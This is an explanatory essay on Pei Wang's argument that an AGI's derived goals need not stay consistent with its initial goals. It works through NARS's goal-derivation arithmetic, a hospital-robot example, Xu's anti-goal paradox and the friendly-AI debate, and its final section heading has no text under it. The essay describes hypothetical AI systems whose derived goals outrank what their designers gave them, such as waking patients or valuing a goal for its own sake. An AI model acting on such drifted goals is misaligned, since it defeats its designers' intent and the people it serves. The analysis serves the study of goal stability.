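# Whether an AGI's Derived Goals Can Stay Consistent with Its Initial Goals

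## The claim and the theory of intelligence behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a computer system whose abilities would range about as widely as a person's, rather than covering one task such as chess or translation. Whoever builds such a system has to give it some initial goals, which will probably be few and broad. To pursue them, the system derives further goals based on its beliefs about the world. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, argues that nothing guarantees that these derived goals will agree with the initial ones, or that the initial ones will prevail if the two conflict. If he is right, choosing an AGI's initial goals carefully is not enough to ensure that it will be friendly.

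People have the same problem with houseplants. A woman wants to keep a plant alive, sees its leaves droop, and sets a goal of watering it every day because she believes drooping plants need water. That belief is reasonable and has served her well before. But this plant is drooping because its roots are already sitting in water and have begun to rot, so the more she waters it, the sooner it dies. Although she still wants the plant to live, the goal she derived from that wish works against it.

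### Intelligence when knowledge and resources fall short

The claim rests on Wang's definition of intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources" (*On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). In his usage, a system has sufficient knowledge for a problem when it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources when it has the time and memory to run that procedure. An ordinary list-sorting program has both. Wang holds that an intelligent system normally lacks them, and he spells this out as three conditions: the system is finite, works in real time, and is open.

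A finite system can process and remember only so much in a given time. Every machine has such limits, but for Wang, a finite system also has to manage them itself. He points out in his online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, that an ordinary computer with a full disk leaves the user to decide how to make space. Working in real time means that new tasks can arrive at any moment, even while the system is busy, and that each comes with some time pressure, so a correct answer may be useless if it is late. Openness means that people can tell the system anything or ask anything of it, as long as they use a form it can read. The system has to respond sensibly even when a new task is beyond its skills or new evidence contradicts its beliefs.

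Wang calls these conditions the Assumption of Insufficient Knowledge and Resources, or AIKR. It describes the system's general situation, and he grants that some tasks will be easy. AIKR is stricter than the "bounded rationality" of Herbert Simon, who studied how people decide with limited information and time. Limited resources can still be enough for some problems, so a merely bounded system could get by if it accepted only those, but Wang rules out that strategy.

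A system in this position can never be certain that a solution is right, because the future may not resemble the past and time pressure forces the system to skip possibilities it knows are relevant. Wang therefore uses "adaptation" to mean an attempt that may fail. An adjustment counts as adaptive if past experience supports it, even when it makes things worse, so the woman with the watering can was adapting.

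A system might instead have unlimited computation and reason from axioms, statements that it treats as permanently true. If its axioms described the world correctly, it could work out the consequences of every possible step before taking any, and discard each new goal that conflicted with its initial goals. Wang makes an explicit exception for such a system, but he doesn't think it is intelligent, or that it tells us much about machines that are.

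Not everyone in the field accepts this. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 that intelligence measures how well an agent achieves goals across a wide range of environments, and they called it superfluous or wrong to include resource limits in the definition. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has no such limits. It starts out ignorant of its environment, but it has infinite computation to weigh every prediction that fits its observations, and it gives more credence to the simpler ones. Legg and Hutter argued that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Wang replies that the label matters less than the behaviour. He argues that systems with limited and with unlimited resources have fundamentally different properties, and that the limited kind need not converge on the unlimited kind as it gets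 more resources. He gives no proof of this last point, which matters because if more computing power did bring a real machine steadily closer to the ideal one, the danger he describes might shrink as machines improved.

Part of the claim is also true by definition. Wang considers a system that derives only those goals it can prove consistent with its initial ones, agrees that people could build it, and says that it would have no intelligence, "like conventional computers". I don't think this makes the claim empty, since no hardware is infinite and no designer foresees every task that a general-purpose machine will meet. But someone who builds a machine for a narrow, well-understood job can accept everything Wang says and still guarantee that its derived goals stay consistent with its initial ones.

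### Initial, derived and parent goals

An *initial goal* is one that someone gives the system from outside. (Wang also calls it an "original" or "input" goal.) A *derived goal* is one that the system produces itself, from a goal it already has (the *parent goal*) and a belief about what would achieve that goal. A parent goal may also be derived, so the goals form a family tree that leads back to the initial ones. Wang applies the same scheme to humans and animals, whose innate drives are their initial goals and whose other motives are all derived.

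A system needs to derive goals because some of the goals it is given, such as Wang's example "to serve people", can't be achieved by any single action. A hospital robot with that instruction might need to bring a patient her tablets this morning, which means opening the medicine cupboard, which means finding the nurse who has the key. None of these steps is in the instruction, and tomorrow they will be different. The first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot may neither injure a human being nor let one come to harm through inaction, also requires derived goals. To follow the second half, a robot would constantly have to work out who was in danger and what would help.

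A conventional program doesn't have this problem because its designer fixed the steps in advance. Wang calls such a system "instinctive", meaning that the links between its goals and its actions don't change after it is formed. An intelligent system can reach the same goal in different ways at different times, so it has to create intermediate goals as it runs, sometimes for situations that have never occurred before.

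Each derivation therefore depends on a belief that achieving goal B will, to some extent, achieve goal A. Wang argues that such beliefs only summarise the system's experience, so unlike logical truths, they can be well supported and still wrong in a particular case. The system can then fully achieve B and, by doing so, make A impossible to achieve.

Wang has spent most of his career on a design that works this way, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, or NARS. It repeatedly applies a fixed set of inference rules to the beliefs and tasks in its memory. It has no axioms, only beliefs that carry a measure of their supporting evidence, and new experience can overturn any of them. Because it can't finish every task, it divides its time among many at once and gives more to those with higher priority. What it derives from a goal depends on which beliefs it selects at that moment, so the same goal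 can lead to different derived goals on different occasions. It also scores how desirable an event is given the various goals it has considered, which Wang calls the event's desire-value, and it pursues only events that score high enough. NARS serves here as an example of a machine under AIKR, though Wang says it need not be the only way to build one.

### The quarrel with friendly AI

Wang's theory predates the dispute. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a master's thesis on reasoning under uncertainty at Peking University in 1986, a doctoral dissertation on NARS at Indiana University in 1995, and a first monograph, *Rigid Flexibility*, in 2006. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, which Wang describes as a "developing" book, presents the same ideas for a wider audience. Its section on the self-organization of goals, where he makes the claim at greatest length, was online by April 2012, when he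 referred an opponent to it.

The opponent was Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AGI safety and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012) records two weeks of letters between them, part of a series of interviews with AGI researchers. Both men thought that AGI would probably arrive this century, that it might threaten human existence, and that making it turn out well would take careful effort. Muehlhauser concluded that researchers should speed up work on safety and slow down work on capabilities. Wang disagreed, partly because under AIKR, whatever a system's initial goals are, its derived goals "are not necessarily their logical implications". A designer could keep full control only by controlling everything the system experiences, which nobody can do in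 practice. He expected friendliness to come mainly from educating such systems, as one educates children. Muehlhauser granted that experience would change a system's instrumental goals, which it wants only for what they bring about, but he expected an advanced system to protect its final goals, which it wants for their own sake. Neither man persuaded the other, and Wang closed the exchange on 20 April by leaving the matter to readers.

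Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used "Friendly AI" in a technical sense, for AI with benevolent motivations that are "reliably stable under self-improvement". Such a machine might make a million changes in a row to its own code, and must still have its original goals at the end. They hoped for guarantees about what the machine is trying to do, given what it knows, but did not promise good outcomes. Their example was the chess computer Deep Blue. Nobody can tell from inspecting it that it will beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it searches for winning positions and not for losing ones. They did not want to program in a fixed list of commandments, because they thought human values so complicated that the machine might have to learn them by observing and questioning people.

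Wang presented *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012) at AGI-12, that year's conference on artificial general intelligence, held in Oxford in December. In it he disputes an assumption from a 2008 chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, that a true AI might remain "knowably stable in its goals" through a large number of self-modifications. Wang objects that only an axiomatic system with unlimited resources could know accurately what its actions will lead to. He adds that an intelligent system's goals inevitably change as its experience grows, and that this needn't be bad, since human nature developed from animal nature and departed from it.

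Part of Wang's objection doesn't count against Yudkowsky and colleagues, who had already conceded that actions have unforeseen results when they gave up on guaranteeing outcomes. But their hope of stable motivations depended on the AI correctly projecting the result of its own modifications, and the objection does apply to that condition. Rewriting its own code is one of the AI's actions, so if a system under AIKR can't be sure of the results of its actions, it can't be sure of the results of modifying itself.

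Wang still appears to hold the theory's premise. *Non-axiomatic Logic* (2025), the second edition of his 2013 book on the formal system behind NARS, still deals with adaptive systems under insufficient knowledge and resources. The publisher describes it as a textbook expansion that keeps the original structure. In 2026 Wang published another book, in Chinese, whose title translates as *Intelligence Theory: The Logic of Adaptation*. These books are weaker evidence that he still holds the claim about goals than a restatement of it would be, so the online book and the 2012 texts remain the sources to rely on for that claim.

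### Two claims in one

Wang's claim has two parts, which he usually states together but which need separate treatment. The first is that, except in "highly simplified situations", derived goals are not guaranteed to be logically consistent with the initial ones. The second is that when goals compete, the original goals "do not always win over derived goals", as he writes in his summary of the chapter. He calls the goal that actually determines what the system does at a given moment the *dominant goal*, and it may well be a derived one.

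In both halves of the claim, Wang denies a guarantee without predicting disaster. He warns against concluding that AI will inevitably get out of control. Even a derived goal that now conflicts with its parent goal came from some goal and some belief, and people can influence a system's beliefs through the experience they give it. Wang also accepts that the initial goals matter, but he objects to treating them as settling the question.

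A remedy for one half may do nothing for the other. Suppose the woman with the houseplant adopts a strict rule that keeping the plant alive overrides everything else she wants. She will go on watering it, because she believes watering keeps it alive and so sees no conflict for the rule to settle. Giving the initial goal absolute priority doesn't protect against a derived goal that the system mistakenly takes to serve it.

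Now suppose she knows everything about plants and correctly concludes that this one needs fresh compost. She hurries out to reach the shop before it closes at six and leaves the plant on the balcony, where the frost kills it. The compost would have helped, but for half an hour the errand took up all her attention. The plant dies this time because of limited resources rather than limited knowledge. Wang expects machines to have the same problem, because a system under AIKR can't consult all its goals before each decision or keep a complete record of which goal came from which.

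## How NARS derives goals and chooses between them

NARS attaches numbers to its beliefs and goals and decides what to do by calculating with them. The formulas use only basic arithmetic, and anyone who knows them can trace a derived goal from the belief that produced it to the point where it outweighs an initial goal.

### Frequency and confidence

The measure of evidence that each belief in NARS carries is a pair of numbers, its *truth-value*. Wang (2010), in *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification*, starts from the amount of positive evidence for a statement, w⁺, and the total amount of evidence for and against it, w. The *frequency* of the statement is the positive share:

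f = w⁺ / w

Its *confidence* reflects how much evidence there is:

c = w / (w + k)

The constant k sets how quickly confidence grows. *Self in NARS, an AGI System* (Wang, Li and Hammer, 2018) uses k = 1 as the default, and all the calculations below use the same value.

If a hospital robot has taken the service lift four times and saved time on three trips, its belief that the lift saves time has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. After 75 successes in 100 trips, the frequency is the same but the confidence is 0.99. Confidence can never reach 1, because that would take infinite evidence. A frequency of 0 is different from ignorance. Four failures in four trips give a truth-value of (0.0, 0.8), while a robot that has never tried the lift has a confidence of 0.

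To compare options, NARS combines a statement's frequency f and confidence c into a single number, the *expectation*, c(f − 0.5) + 0.5. It estimates how often the statement will hold in the near future. With no evidence it is 0.5, and it moves towards the frequency as evidence comes in. *Inference Rules*, a page of Wang's course notes, gives the example of choosing between an answer that was right 19 times out of 20 and one that was right n times out of n. With k = 1 the two tie when n is 6, so seven successes without a failure beat the longer record. With a larger k, it would take more successes without a failure to beat it.

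### Desire-values

A goal in NARS is an event that the system tries to bring about, and each goal has a score called its desire-value. Wang defines the desire-value of an event S as the truth-value of the statement "S leads to D", where D is the system's overall desired state. *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI* (Wang and Hammer, 2015) describes D as the state that satisfies all the system's goals. If the system believes that S has ten consequences, nine good for its goals and one bad, the desire-value of S has a frequency of 0.9. NARS therefore treats a desire as a belief about what an event leads to, and needs no separate arithmetic for desires.

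D exists only in the definition, and NARS never stores it or spells it out. Wang and Hammer argue that its content doesn't matter as long as it is the same each time it enters a calculation. That condition is not easy to meet, because Wang's specification defines D as a summary of the system's *current* goals, which change. A desire-value from last week may reflect goals that the system has since dropped. Under the specification, NARS lowers the confidence of evidence about one moment when applying it to another, which should weaken outdated desire-values without removing them.

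A desire-value also doesn't show whether a goal is initial or derived. According to *Goal Generation and Management in NARS* (Hahm, Xu and Wang, 2021), each new copy of NARS starts with no goals and receives its initial goals while running. NARS first processes initial and derived goals in the same way, by merging each new goal into the desire-value of the event it concerns. It keeps a limited record of where a derived goal came from, but the rule that decides what to pursue doesn't use that record. An initial goal's only advantage is the desire-value the user gave it.

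### Reasoning backwards from a goal

If NARS believes that B leads to A and observes B, it concludes that A will follow. It derives goals by using the same rule in reverse. If it has the goal A and believes that B leads to A, it derives the goal B. In general, it derives B from A and a belief when achieving B, together with that belief, would let it infer A.

Hahm and colleagues illustrate this with a NARS agent whose only initial goal is to touch a finish line. They tell it beforehand that it can jump over obstacles. When an obstacle blocks its path, it derives the goal of jumping, jumps, and continues towards the line.

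When NARS works on a goal it has decided to pursue, it first checks whether the goal event is already happening, in which case there is nothing to do. If the goal is an *operation* (something the system can do directly, such as braking), NARS carries it out. Otherwise it searches its beliefs for ways to reach the goal and derives further goals from them. Many of these beliefs are about the result an operation has under a certain condition. For example, the hospital robot may believe that pressing the call button brings the lift if the lift is working. If it has the goal of bringing the lift and sees that the lift is working, it derives the goal of pressing the button.

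The desire-value of the new goal depends on the parent goal and on the belief that connects them. If the belief has the truth-value (f₁, c₁) and the parent goal has the desire-value (f₂, c₂), the deduction formula gives the derived goal

(f₁f₂, f₁f₂c₁c₂)

All four numbers lie between 0 and 1, and confidence is always below 1, so the derived goal's frequency can't be higher than its parent's and its confidence must be lower. Any parent worth pursuing has an expectation above 0.5, so a goal derived from it once will have a lower expectation. Each further step weakens the goal again. If an initial goal and all the beliefs used in the derivations have the value (1.0, 0.9), the initial goal has an expectation of 0.95, and the next three goals in the chain have expectations of 0.905, 0.865 and 0.828. If every derived goal got its support from a single chain of derivations, none could outrank the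 initial goal it came from.

Some derived goals start out weaker still because they rest on beliefs that NARS reached by induction, which generalises from cases, or by abduction, which reasons from an effect to a possible cause. Hahm and colleagues describe a goal derived in this way as an educated guess. Wang and colleagues explain that the confidence of a conclusion from one inductive or abductive step can't exceed 0.5 when k is 1. A goal derived from such a belief and a parent goal at (1.0, 0.9) would have an expectation of at most 0.725.

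### Pooling the evidence

Different lines of reasoning often lead to the same derived goal, and NARS combines the resulting desire-values with its *revision* rule. The rule converts each desire-value into amounts of positive and negative evidence, adds up each kind, and calculates a new desire-value from the totals. With k = 1, a confidence of c corresponds to c/(1 − c) units of evidence, so a confidence of 0.9 means nine units. Combining evidence always raises the confidence. The new frequency is an average of the old ones, weighted by the amount of evidence each is based on.

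NARS also uses revision to take account of conflicts between goals. Wang and Hammer describe a system that strongly desires S2 because it would help to achieve S1. The system then considers another goal, S3, which it believes it can achieve only if S2 doesn't happen. This gives S2 a second desire-value with a low frequency, and revision merges the two. Depending on the total evidence, the system may stop pursuing S2 even though S1 still supports it. In the section *The self-organization of goals* of his online book, Wang explains that if the system acted immediately on every derived goal, it might find out afterwards that it had destroyed a more important one.

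Revision can also correct beliefs. In an example from *Inference Rules*, two beliefs, each with a frequency of 1.0, together imply a third statement that the system has strong evidence against. After some processing, the frequency of the better-supported belief falls to 0.86 and that of the other to 0.47. So if a derived goal keeps failing to serve its parent, the system can come to doubt the belief responsible, but only after experiencing the failures.

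Pooling makes sense only if the evidence is independent, since otherwise a system could become more confident by counting the same evidence more than once. NARS therefore numbers its inputs and gives each conclusion a "stamp" that lists the inputs it came from. If two stamps share a number, NARS keeps the more confident conclusion instead of merging the two. But a stamp has a maximum length, and NARS discards whatever doesn't fit. Wang admits that the check can therefore miss an overlap between conclusions that rest on many inputs, which he considers undesirable but unavoidable for a system with limited resources.

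### The decision to pursue a goal

Beliefs and desires in NARS are matters of degree, but acting on them requires a yes or a no. Hahm and colleagues give the rule as

d > T

where d is the expectation of the goal's desire-value, c(f − 0.5) + 0.5, and T is a threshold. They describe T as a personality parameter that represents how cautious the system is. A derived goal usually has to gather support from several derivations before it passes, whereas a user can give an initial goal a value high enough to pass immediately. *The self-organization of goals* adds that when two goals call for conflicting actions, the one with the higher desire-value wins.

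The rule has varied between versions. Wang's 2010 specification sets the threshold above 0.5 and also takes into account how plausible it is that the system can achieve the goal. *Problem Solving and Decision Making*, another page of his course notes, keeps the plausibility check. In 2018, Wang and colleagues described lowering a confidence threshold in highly emotional situations so that the system could react quickly. Hahm and colleagues used a constant threshold in 2021 and left a context-dependent one for later versions. *DriftScript* (2026), which presents a language for programming NARS agents, describes an engine that carries out an operation when its expectation exceeds a threshold the user can set.

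NARS's approach differs from standard decision theory, in which an agent has a list of possible actions, a probability for each outcome and a single function that scores outcomes, and picks the action with the highest expected score. Wang and Hammer argue that a general-purpose system has no such list or function, because its goals are many, they change, and they often have no common scale. NARS considers candidate goals one at a time and decides whether to pursue each one. If no goal passes the threshold, it can do nothing. When the options are fixed and mutually exclusive, Wang and Hammer say, NARS will choose the same action as the standard method, because evidence for one option counts as evidence against the others.

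### Priority is a separate matter

NARS gives each goal a priority, separate from its desire-value, that governs the goal's processing time. Beliefs and concepts have priorities too. Wang and colleagues describe a cycle in which the system selects a concept, then a task within it (which may be a goal), then a belief, and derives whatever follows from the task and the belief. Each selection is random, but items with higher priority are more likely to be chosen. When a store is full, the system removes the item with the lowest priority.

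Priority depends partly on how useful an item has been and how relevant it is to the current situation. Desire-value also influences priority, since the system gives more attention to concepts it strongly likes or dislikes, but the two can still differ. For example, a robot may strongly want its battery to last for years but spend no time on that goal this afternoon.

Wang sometimes measures a goal's dominance by its priority, but he also writes that when goals conflict, the one with the higher desire-value wins. These statements are consistent if priority determines which goals and beliefs the system considers, and desire-value determines which of the considered goals it pursues. A goal generally needs both high priority and a high desire-value to become dominant.

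Initial goals have no special protection here either. Hahm and colleagues write that over a very long lifetime, a system may stop desiring the goals it began with. They suggest users could prevent this by re-entering those goals from time to time. Under Wang's 2010 specification, each repetition counts as new evidence, so re-entering a goal would raise its desire-value and bring it back to the system's attention.

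### A worked example

Imagine that the hospital robot has four initial goals:

- **A1:** let the patients sleep at night
- **A2:** deliver medicines on time
- **A3:** deliver meals while they are hot
- **A4:** get blood samples to the laboratory quickly

It also has an idea, B, to drive at top speed. The example and its arithmetic are original to this report and use Wang's formulas.

Each initial goal has a desire-value of (1.0, 0.9), which gives it an expectation of 0.95. The robot believes that top speed serves A2, A3 and A4, and each of these beliefs has a truth-value of (1.0, 0.9). It doesn't yet know that its motor whines at top speed and wakes the patients.

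| Support for B | Frequency | Confidence | Expectation (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A2 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.905 |
| From A2 and A3 | 1.0 | 0.895 | 0.948 |
| From A2, A3 and A4 | 1.0 | 0.927 | 0.964 |
| From A2, A3 and A4, with A1 against | 0.75 | 0.945 | 0.736 |

A single derivation gives B about 4.26 units of positive evidence, less than half of the nine units behind each initial goal. Two derivations give it 8.53, still just under nine, and three give it 12.79. Driving at top speed is then more desirable to the robot than letting the patients sleep or any of the three goals it is supposed to serve. This can happen even if all the robot's beliefs about deliveries are true.

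The result depends on the evidence being independent, which it is here because B's support comes from three separate goals and three separate beliefs. If the robot had inferred all three beliefs from the same test drive, their stamps would overlap and revision would not apply. B would keep its strongest single value, 0.905, and remain below A1. But if the stamps were too long for the system to notice the overlap, B would rise to 0.964 based on evidence from only one drive. The same error could even raise a derived goal above its only parent, if the system counted one derivation three times.

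Now suppose the robot learns that top speed wakes the patients. If this gives B a fourth desire-value of (0.0, 0.81), as strong as each of the others but negative, B's expectation falls to 0.736. That is far below the 0.95 of the initial goal, A1, but the robot can't carry out A1 directly. It has to drive slowly to let the patients sleep, so the competition is between driving fast and driving slowly.

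The outcome depends on what the robot believes about driving slowly. If it knows only that slow driving lets patients sleep, slow driving has an expectation of 0.905 and the robot chooses it. If it also believes that slow driving makes the medicines late, the meals cold and the samples useless, one goal favours slow driving and three oppose it, so its expectation is 0.264. The robot then chooses to drive fast, which has an expectation of 0.736, as long as the threshold is lower than that. A1 loses even though the robot has considered all its goals and made no mistake about any of them. To prevent this, the designer would have to give A1 a much higher initial desire-value than the others, or add a rule that NARS doesn't have.

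The correction from 0.964 to 0.736 also happens only if the robot has learned about the noise and selects that belief before it sets off. It may not know about the noise, or may not have time to consider it. Wang and Hammer point out that a system usually derives a goal as a means to one other goal, without considering how it affects the rest. NARS considers those effects later, one belief at a time, and may decide before it has considered them all.

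### A car and a pedestrian

Hahm and colleagues show how NARS resolves a conflict between goals in a simple driving scene. They give a NARS-controlled car some background knowledge, two operations (drive and brake) and two initial goals, to drive forward and not to hit pedestrians. The goals are compatible on an empty road but conflict when a pedestrian appears in the middle of it. As the system works on the goal of not hitting pedestrians, it can derive a goal to brake and another not to drive, which together make it brake and keep it from driving on.

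The scene shows that NARS can handle a conflict between goals without ranking them in advance. It is weaker evidence of how NARS behaves when it is ignorant or short of time, because Hahm and colleagues taught the car what it needed to know, the pedestrian was plainly visible, and only two goals conflicted. Both were initial goals, so the car didn't have to overcome a derived goal with support from several sources, like top speed in the hospital.

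### Avoiding hurt by pressing the button

One of the car's goals is to avoid something. In NARS, people have usually written "avoid G" as the goal "not-G". Hahm and colleagues (2021), for example, defined a negative goal as a negated event that the system wants. In *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026), Bowen Xu, one of those colleagues, argues that this is a mistake and shows how it can lead a system to do what harms it.

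His example has a button, a light, and a system whose goal is to avoid being hurt. The system believes that pressing the button when the light is on often leads to hurt (frequency 0.7), and that pressing it in general is usually followed by no hurt (frequency 0.9). Both beliefs have a confidence of 0.99. A sensible agent would never press the button, since pressing is dangerous when the light is on and pointless when it is off.

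The system's goal is written as "not-hurt", and it believes that pressing the button usually leads to not-hurt, so backward inference makes pressing a goal. Putting Xu's numbers through the deduction formula gives pressing an expectation of about 0.853, enough to pass many thresholds. When the light comes on, the belief about the danger counts against pressing. But its frequency is only 0.7, while the belief in favour has 0.9, so the system may press anyway.

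People can make the same mistake by concluding that humming protects them when they cross a road, because nearly everyone who hums while crossing gets across unhurt. Xu's paradox is a derivation on paper, not a recorded failure of a running system, and it depends on a convention for writing goals that, as he notes, isn't part of Wang's logic. Still, the car's goal of not hitting pedestrians has exactly this form. A car that has driven a lot on empty roads could learn that driving is nearly always followed by not hitting anyone, and take that as a reason to drive.

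The button system derives a goal that defeats its initial goal, although both of its beliefs are well supported. More knowledge about the button wouldn't necessarily help, because the fault lies in how the goal was written and how the rules interpret it. A designer can fix that fault. The problem Wang describes is somewhat different, because it comes from insufficient knowledge and resources, which a designer can't fix.

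Xu's remedy is to distinguish wanting "not-G" from wanting to avoid G. For avoidance, he introduces the *anti-goal*, an event that leads to the opposite of the system's desired state. Anti-goals spread backwards through beliefs as goals do. If hurt is an anti-goal and pressing in the light leads to hurt, pressing in the light also becomes an anti-goal, and the system refrains from it. The belief that pressing usually isn't followed by hurt no longer gives the system a reason to press.

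Sometimes, though, avoiding harm requires action. Xu therefore adds an operation called *prevent*, which turns the anti-goal G into the goal of preventing G. The system may conclude that an action prevents an event only if it has evidence that the event happens without the action and doesn't happen with it. Xu's example is a fan in a hot room. The machine stays cool when the fan is on and overheats when the fan is off, so the system can infer that the fan prevents overheating. Humming while crossing the road would fail this test, because people who cross silently also get across.

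To check the rules, Xu built a minimal system and ran it in four situations. In two of them, it had to press a button, either to get food or to prevent hurt. In the other two, it had to leave the button alone because pressing either caused hurt or prevented food. Each run lasted 160 cycles. For the first 80, the system tried both pressing and not pressing, then it followed the goals it had inferred. It made the right choice in all four situations, and almost no further hurt occurred once it stopped experimenting.

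Xu presents this as a check of the logic, not an evaluation of a full NARS. The four situations contain only a light, a button, food and hurt, so they don't show whether a system with thousands of beliefs would find the right contrasts in time. Learning to prevent something takes more steps than learning to avoid causing it, because the system has to notice that an event it expected didn't happen. Xu points to a similar pattern in people. Guitart-Masip and colleagues found in 2012 that participants learned more easily to act for a reward, or to hold back to avoid punishment, than to act to avoid punishment or hold back for a reward.

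### The formulas that Wang left open

Xu also remarks that Wang's book on the logic, including its 2025 edition, doesn't explicitly specify how to calculate desire-values for the individual goal rules. Programmers had to work out the calculations themselves. *Class TruthFunctions*, a page of documentation for the OpenNARS program, lists four functions designed specially for desire-values and marks each "To be refined". As a general principle, Xu proposes rewriting the goal as a statement about the desired state, finding the matching rule for forward reasoning, and copying its formula. For the ordinary step from a goal to a means, this gives the deduction formula used above, (f₁f₂, f₁f₂c₁c₂). According to Xu, some earlier work used (f₁f₂, c₁c₂) instead.

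The two formulas agree on the support that B gets from A2, A3 and A4, because all the frequencies there are 1.0, but they disagree about the conflict with A1. Suppose the hospital robot has found that the patients don't sleep whenever it drives at top speed. It records this as the belief that top speed leads to sleep, with a truth-value of (0.0, 0.9). The older formula turns that belief into a desire-value of (0.0, 0.81) for B, which lowers B to 0.736. The deduction formula gives (0.0, 0.0), which is no evidence, so B stays at 0.964 and the robot speeds through the ward at night even though it has considered that belief.

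Xu's new rules can produce the missing evidence in another way. Since letting the patients sleep is a goal, preventing their sleep becomes an anti-goal. If the robot believes with a truth-value of (1.0, 0.9) that top speed prevents sleep, top speed becomes an anti-goal with a value of (1.0, 0.81). Swapping the positive and negative evidence turns this into a desire-value of (0.0, 0.81), and B falls to 0.736 as before. But the robot first has to learn that top speed *prevents* sleep by comparing nights when it drove fast with nights when it didn't.

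## Four ways a derived goal can part from its initial goal

The hospital robot could wake the patients knowingly, because other goals outweighed their sleep, while the woman who overwatered her houseplant was wrong about what it needed. Wang's claim covers both cases. Within a few paragraphs, *A General Theory of Intelligence* discusses goals that outlast their purpose, then goals that rest on a bad belief, and then benign goals with "evil" consequences.

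These failures have different causes. A derived goal B can part from its initial goal A in four ways:

- The belief that B would bring about A was false.
- The belief was true, but circumstances changed.
- The system keeps pursuing B after it has achieved, dropped or forgotten A.
- B outranks A when the two conflict.

One example can show all four ways. Suppose the hospital robot's initial goal, A, is to deliver blood samples to the laboratory in a condition fit for testing. From A it derives goal B, to keep its carrying box full of ice.

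In each case, the robot may have made a mistake or its values may have changed. We can tell which by imagining that it has every relevant fact and plenty of time to think. If it then gives up B for the sake of A, it had only made a mistake. If it keeps B even though B no longer helps any goal that people gave it, it has come to value B as an end in itself.

### The belief was false

The robot has seen nurses carry blood on ice and concludes that ice keeps any sample fit for testing. But the doctors on its ward mostly want to measure potassium. In chilled blood, potassium leaks out of the red cells and the test gives too high a reading, so the robot spoils more samples when it fills its box more reliably.

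This is a mistake, but the robot's values haven't changed. If someone told it about potassium, it would leave out the ice. It could also learn this from experience, but only if it hears of the failure and works out which belief caused it. The laboratory might throw the sample away without telling the robot, or the robot might blame a slow lift.

The error is harder to find when the belief is usually right. If only one sample in ten is for potassium, the belief that ice keeps samples usable has a frequency of 0.9. That looks good, so the robot keeps icing every sample and spoiling the potassium ones. More trips won't help unless they lead the robot to a narrower belief about potassium.

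Long derivations make this kind of failure more likely. To fill its box, the robot has to reach the ice machine, which means getting into the kitchen, which means finding the cook, and so on. Each step depends on a belief, and the last goal serves A in the intended way only if every belief in the chain is right. Suppose each is right with probability 0.95, a figure chosen only for illustration. The probability that the whole chain is right is then

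0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 after ten steps, and 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 after twenty.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If all ten beliefs came from the same floor plan, they might all be right when the plan was current and all wrong when it was out of date. The chain would then be right with probability 0.95, however long it was. Dependence can also lower the chain's probability of being right. If no two beliefs were ever wrong at the same time, the chances of error would add up, so a ten-step chain would be right only half the time and a twenty-step chain would never be right.

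It also assumes that nobody corrects an error. If the robot caught and fixed four out of five errors before acting on them, each step would be right with probability 0.99. The chain would then hold with probability 0.90 after ten steps and 0.82 after twenty. A robot that finds the kitchen locked can tell at once that something is wrong, but it may discover a false potassium reading hours later or never. The danger therefore depends less on the length of the chain than on how many steps can fail without the robot noticing.

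A wrong belief doesn't always prevent the robot from achieving A, either. It may only waste the robot's time, or the samples may arrive fit by luck. The 0.60 is the probability that the reasoning is right throughout, not the probability of success.

NARS partly allows for long chains, since each derivation weakens the goal. Ten beliefs, each with a frequency of 0.95, reduce a fully desired goal to a frequency of about 0.60. After twenty such steps the frequency is below 0.5, so the goal can't pass any threshold above 0.5 on that support alone. But the calculation only accounts for failures the system has experienced, so a false belief that hasn't failed yet counts with a frequency of 1.0.

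### Circumstances changed

Suppose the ward treats liver patients, and the doctors want to measure ammonia. Ammonia builds up in a warm blood sample, so the robot is right to use ice. Then the ward switches to kidney patients and potassium tests. Nobody tells the robot, so it keeps filling its box with ice.

Again the robot is mistaken and would stop if it knew the facts. When it acts, it is no different from a robot whose belief was false from the start, but preventing the failure would have required something different. A more careful check when the robot first derived B might have revealed the problem with potassium, whereas here that check would have found nothing wrong. The robot would have to check again later, and under AIKR it doesn't have time to keep rechecking everything it believes.

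The robot can learn from its failures, but long experience makes it learn more slowly. If ice has worked on 99 trips and NARS gives all the evidence equal weight, the robot needs 99 failures before the frequency of its belief falls to one half. A newer robot with four successes needs only four failures. NARS reduces this problem by discounting old evidence, but a system that discounts it too quickly also loses lessons that still hold.

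### The parent goal is gone

The hospital installs pneumatic tubes that carry samples to the laboratory. The staff tell the robot that it no longer has to deliver blood, and it drops A. The next morning it fills its box with ice as usual, and the kitchen runs short.

The robot may not have thought about what the ice was for. If so, it made a mistake even though it lacked no fact about the world, because it hadn't had time to connect two things it knew. A reminder would be enough to stop it. Or it may know that the samples now go by tube and fetch ice anyway because it has come to want a full box, which would mean its values have changed.

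Learning more about blood, ice or tubes wouldn't repair a change of values, because the robot has no false belief about them to correct. But if the robot learned that its trips to the ice machine delayed the medicines, its goal of delivering them on time would give it a reason to make fewer trips.

NARS can produce this failure through ordinary revision, which doesn't subtract A's support from B's desire-value when A is gone. NARS may eventually delete B to make room in its memory, so the robot might stop fetching ice without ever having learned that the goal was pointless.

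Muraven (2017), in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, draws on research on self-control to list four other reasons people leave a goal. People look for a new goal when they have met the old one, when they make too little progress, when something around them signals a more important goal, or when they tire of suppressing their other desires. Muraven argues that without such fatigue, a system might pursue a goal to excess. A robot with the same mechanisms would probably stop fetching ice eventually, but it might stop because it was tired of the task or had something more urgent to do, rather than because it noticed that A was gone. The same fatigue could also make it give up on ice while the samples still needed it.

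### The derived goal wins

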